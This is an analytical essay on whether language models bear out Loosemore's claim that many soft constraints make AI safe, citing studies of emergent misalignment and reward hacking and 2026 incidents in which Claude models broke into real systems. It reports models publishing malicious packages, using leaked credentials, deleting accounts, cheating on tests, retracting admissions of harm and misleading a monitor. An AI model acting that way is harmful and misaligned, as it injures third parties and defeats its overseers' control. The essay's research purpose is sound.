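Even if human minds do work by relaxation, the architecture may not fully explain how people behave, because people also share bodies and needs that machines wouldn't. In his 2015 post, Sotala quotes a commenter, Eric L., who thought a machine might start with roughly human views on animal welfare and then come to value a cow's life as much as a person's. Eric L. suggested that human morality may be slowly moving that way too, but people eat meat and a machine doesn't. On energy use, he thought the machine might be slower to change than people, since it would depend on electricity as people depend on food. Sotala had independently come to think that values grow out of needs, and he concluded that similar values might require very similar needs.

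People also have limited power. Sotala argued in the comments that learning human values can't require perfect accuracy, because each generation passes them on imperfectly and the results are still tolerable. A commenter, Daniel, replied that this is why nobody trusts any individual with absolute power. He pointed out that people sell sugar and take drugs, but none of them has ever been able to put everyone who gets in their way on dopamine.

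Other people also catch many mistakes. A court hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer, and if each bends the evidence, they bend it in different directions. This works because neither can silence the other. When a group shares a belief and stops listening to outsiders, it can keep that belief despite almost any evidence. Oeberst and colleagues mention members of a doomsday cult who, when the world didn't end on the predicted day, reinterpreted this to fit their existing beliefs.

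The seven billion examples all have human needs and roughly human abilities, and they live among others who can object. Loosemore remarked that zero "is not a good number to quote" when making claims about what logical AIs will inevitably do, but there have also been no swarm relaxation systems as powerful as the nanny AI he discusses.

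## What do today's language models show?

Since 2015, developers have built very capable language models whose behaviour comes from billions of learned weights and hardly any hand-written rules. Loosemore had already claimed deep learning as support for his view by borrowing LeCun's phrase about its effectiveness. If language models are systems of many soft constraints, their successes and failures are evidence about his claim.

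### Attention as one step of recall

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each word or piece of a word (a token) as a list of numbers. Their central operation, attention, lets one token collect information from others. The collecting token has a query q, and each token it can draw on has a key k and a value. The weight of token i is

e^(β q·kᵢ) / Σ e^(β q·kⱼ)

where q·k is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, so a key that matches the query well gets a large weight. For lists of d numbers, β is usually 1/√d. The result is the average of the values, using these weights.

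In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2021), Ramsauer and colleagues showed that this is also one step of recall in a modern Hopfield network. Apart from a constant, the energy of that network in state x is

E = ½ x·x − (1/β) log Σ e^(β ξ·x)

where the sum runs over the stored patterns ξ. The slope of this energy is zero where x equals a weighted average of the patterns, with the same weights as in attention. One step of recall replaces x with that average. If the query is the current state, and the keys and values are both the stored patterns, the two calculations are identical.

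Dehghani lists several ways a whole transformer differs from such a network. The transformer usually learns its keys and values separately, so a step needn't lower any energy. It also passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights, instead of repeating one step until the state stops changing.

A small calculation shows how much that last difference can matter. Suppose the network stores random patterns of 64 entries, each +1 or −1, and starts exactly at one of them, with β at the usual 1/8. That pattern scores 8, and the others typically score between −1 and 1.

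| Stored patterns | Weight on the right one after one step | After two steps | After settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 16% | about 0.1% |

With 1,000 stored patterns, the network gives a fairly good answer after one step, but if it kept running, it would settle into an average of all of them. Stopping early can therefore help, but it also means that a transformer isn't guaranteed to reach the state of mutual consistency that Loosemore relied on.

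Most language models also can't revise their reading of an earlier token, the way listeners do when later words help them interpret a sound halfway between "to" and "the". They interpret each token using only the tokens before it, so a later word affects only what comes next. Whatever the model writes, including its mistakes, also stays in its input.

The training of a language model resembles Loosemore's design less than the finished model does. Developers first train the model to predict the next token, then to earn a reward for its answers and actions. Each stage has a single explicit objective, which Loosemore would call a single point of failure. The finished model, however, contains no line that states either objective. Language models are therefore a reasonable test of what many learned constraints can do, but a poor test of what settling adds.

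### Filling in what people leave out

Today's language models rarely show the crude literalism of the old stories. A model asked for a packing list for Norway in January will include warm clothes even if the user doesn't mention the cold. Barnett made a similar point about GPT-4's judgments of outcomes, and researchers have since measured how well models infer what people leave unstated.

In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang and colleagues left requirements out of requests and found that models still met them about 41% of the time. Requests with missing requirements were also twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording, with accuracy sometimes dropping by more than 20 percentage points.

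Models can also miss stated requirements when there are too many of them. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) asked models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. Including any one keyword is trivial, so the difficulty came from having to include them all.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem remains. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

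These misreadings are the kind a hurried colleague might make. They support Loosemore's expectation that a system with a lot of relevant knowledge won't confuse happiness with a dopamine drip, but not his stronger claim that the remaining differences will always be harmless. A model that infers an unstated requirement from one wording of a request may miss it in another.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

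In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes and didn't tell them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model gave malicious advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

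The most informative result came from a control in which the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on those examples didn't become broadly misaligned. The code was the same in both sets, so the models apparently generalized from what providing it meant in each context.

Later work made the effect easier to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers traced much of the effect to an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters, and found that a few hundred good examples could reverse it.

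This is a failure of motivation, because the model understands a request for help but gives harmful help. It also shows a drawback of connecting everything to everything. The effects of training on one kind of deception seem to have spread to the rest of the model's conduct through the kind of links that Loosemore was counting on to correct mistakes. The quick repair suggests that the effects of good examples can spread the same way, though someone has to notice the problem first.

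### Cheating and saying so

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's model o3, when told to speed up a program, found the answer the scoring code had already computed and returned it. After one such case, METR asked the model ten times whether its approach matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

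A large body of similar evidence comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic had another model search its training records for episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the constraint. The search flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of episodes from Mythos 5's training, depending on the stage. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued roughly that the tests wouldn't check. In one, the model wrote that force-quitting a program was technically a violation, but that only the final state of the file would count.

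These episodes are hard to explain as misreadings, because the model states the rule before breaking it. They fit the earlier energy calculation, in which a network got every fact right and still installed the drip. However, the rate of these episodes didn't rise during training, so the rewards weren't clearly strengthening the behavior.

A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. It then tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with the insecure code, how far the misbehaviour spread depended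 on what the original act meant in context.

Anthropic found something similar in a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. (In July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's real systems.) None of eight standard Claude models carried out the simulated attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs.

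### Four break-ins

The September assessment mainly covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. All the tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a configuration error.

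| Model | What it did | How it described its targets | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used a security firm's leaked credentials | Simulated | Both |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognized the company and stopped | Both, more misreading |
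| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | Both |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another party's machine after failing to abort the task | Part of the exercise | Mostly misreading |

The last column is an interpretation, and Anthropic changed its mind about how to classify these cases. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged the first three closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company accepted that they believed it. By September, it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had inferred too much about their beliefs from what they wrote.

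### A simulation that explained everything

Mythos 5 looked for a way in and found a document telling the fictional company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognize the authorities that issued the security certificates and because the year on the computers was 2026.

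To publish the package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number and eventually found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that routinely scan new software. The model mistook their scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

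The evidence against the plan was plentiful and easy to understand, so this resembles what Loosemore said couldn't happen. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, in isolation, to other copies of Mythos 5, and these copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified real-world evidence in about 1% of cases.

Part of that gap is reasonable. The copies didn't know about the exercise, and such tests often include realistic details, so anyone told to expect a simulation should discount those details. But small hints add up if they are independent. If each output were only 5% more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, 200 of them would multiply the odds of being on the real internet by about 17,000. Mythos 5 never let the hints add up, because it explained them all by assuming a simulation elaborate enough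 to produce anything, and no realistic detail could count against that assumption.

Mythos 5 behaved much like the earlier network whose outer units copied a hub against their own evidence. The framing of the task had the same effect as the hub, and hundreds of separate observations had almost no independent influence. Nobody has shown, though, that Mythos 5 contains anything like a single overriding unit.

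The model also became more certain of its reading as it went on. Anthropic stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero. The students in Holyoak and Simon's study likewise became more certain as they worked through a case, although their evidence was evenly balanced and the model's wasn't.

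### When belief changes and behaviour doesn't

The model's false belief that the internet wasn't real does not fully explain the attack. Anthropic edited the record just before the model committed to its plan, giving it stronger evidence that the internet was real, and let it continue many times from there. The share of runs in which the model said the internet was real or might be rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on taking actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one run, it wrote that it was looking at either the real PyPI or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

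The model avoided its original route only when told explicitly that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of runs.

Reminders about the rules worked only briefly. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it read, 55% of the time after one further turn of its own activity, and 40% of the time after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The model had understood the instruction in every case, but its own recent text gradually outweighed it. In a system of weak constraints, this can happen to any instruction that is given once and not repeated.

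This case involves both failures. Mythos 5 understood the task and knew that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, but it misread its situation. It also kept going when it thought the situation might be real, and it readily accepted the misreading when that was convenient. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after admitting some chance of harm, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

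The same written reasoning also misled a monitor, which shows that a persuasive explanation can lead a monitor to repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Anthropic ran a monitoring system, itself built on a language model, over the record. It flagged only about 1% of the actions with that reasoning included, but about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results.

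These figures warrant caution because the company was investigating its own product and used language models to classify most of the answers. Each test also started partway through an attack that the model had already begun. Comparisons between edited versions of the same record are more trustworthy than the absolute rates, and the finding that belief changed but behaviour didn't comes from such a comparison.

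### Three other ways to go wrong

The internal research model took more care. After its target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, then wrongly concluded it was a sealed replica. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Later it recognized a real company's name and stopped, which the July report had treated as an encouraging sign.

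Replaying that moment made the model's decision to back off look more like luck, because it did so within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic couldn't tell which was the case.

Yet the model always backed off when its reasoning contained a statement that the target was real. It also abandoned the task every time, within four turns of losing its target, if the instructions let it quit without penalty. This is the best evidence in these incidents for Loosemore's side, because the model acted on a correct reading once that reading was firmly in place.

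When asked, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that its target was a real company. It mistakenly thought it had permission to attack because it assumed that the company must be part of the exercise, given that it could reach the company's site and the name matched. When Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack and whether that authorization covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

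Opus 4.7 acted against the real site in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made no difference. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. An explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. These results confirmed that the mistake lay in failing to raise the question of permission, since the model could apply the rule but raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. Loosemore's argument assumes that relevant knowledge influences every plan without prompting.

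The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort, but the test software ignored the command because of a fault. By the time it had tried to give up seven more times during the run, it had broken into someone else's machine and read a person's private information. Anthropic has studied this case least. A model's willingness to stop and ask for help does no good if nothing is set up to act on the request.

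In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error. The model still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### The same network, trained differently

If resistance to such failures came from having many weak constraints, networks of the same design should resist them about equally well. Anthropic's September assessment tests this fairly directly. Researchers continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 in two ways. One branch became the released model. The other also practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, on which it was rewarded only for accepting failure.

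A grader then scored both for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The starting version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the other branch 2.8. Anthropic had early versions of these tasks but left them out, partly because employees found the model without them more usable, and it now calls that decision a mistake.

Comparisons between released models suggest the same conclusion, though the models differ in more than one respect. In simulated exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. All the harmful runs involved a belief that something in the scenario was fake. That belief was correct, so the rates are hard to interpret.

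Training may also have taught the models to believe that they are in a simulation. Many of their practice tasks use mock websites, where that belief is true. A model that assumes it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure will usually be right in training, much like the agent that learned to run to the end of the level. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this idea to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as paying with a colleague's credit card. The poisoning experiments found that even a small number of examples can be enough to influence a model when nothing else in training contradicts them.

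### Why the present risk was judged low

None of these incidents came close to the disasters Loosemore wrote about. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that this was up from "very low". The report bases its rating on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that the known kinds of misalignment would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment across all situations would probably have come to light.

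In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

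The absence of a disaster gives Loosemore's view little support, because METR based its low rating on the models' limited ability. If METR had based it on their values or their grasp of what people want, the rating would be evidence that learned constraints keep a capable system safe. Instead, it is weak evidence of how the same constraints would work in a stronger system. The rating is also unlikely to hold for long. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's hardest available tasks were no longer enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.
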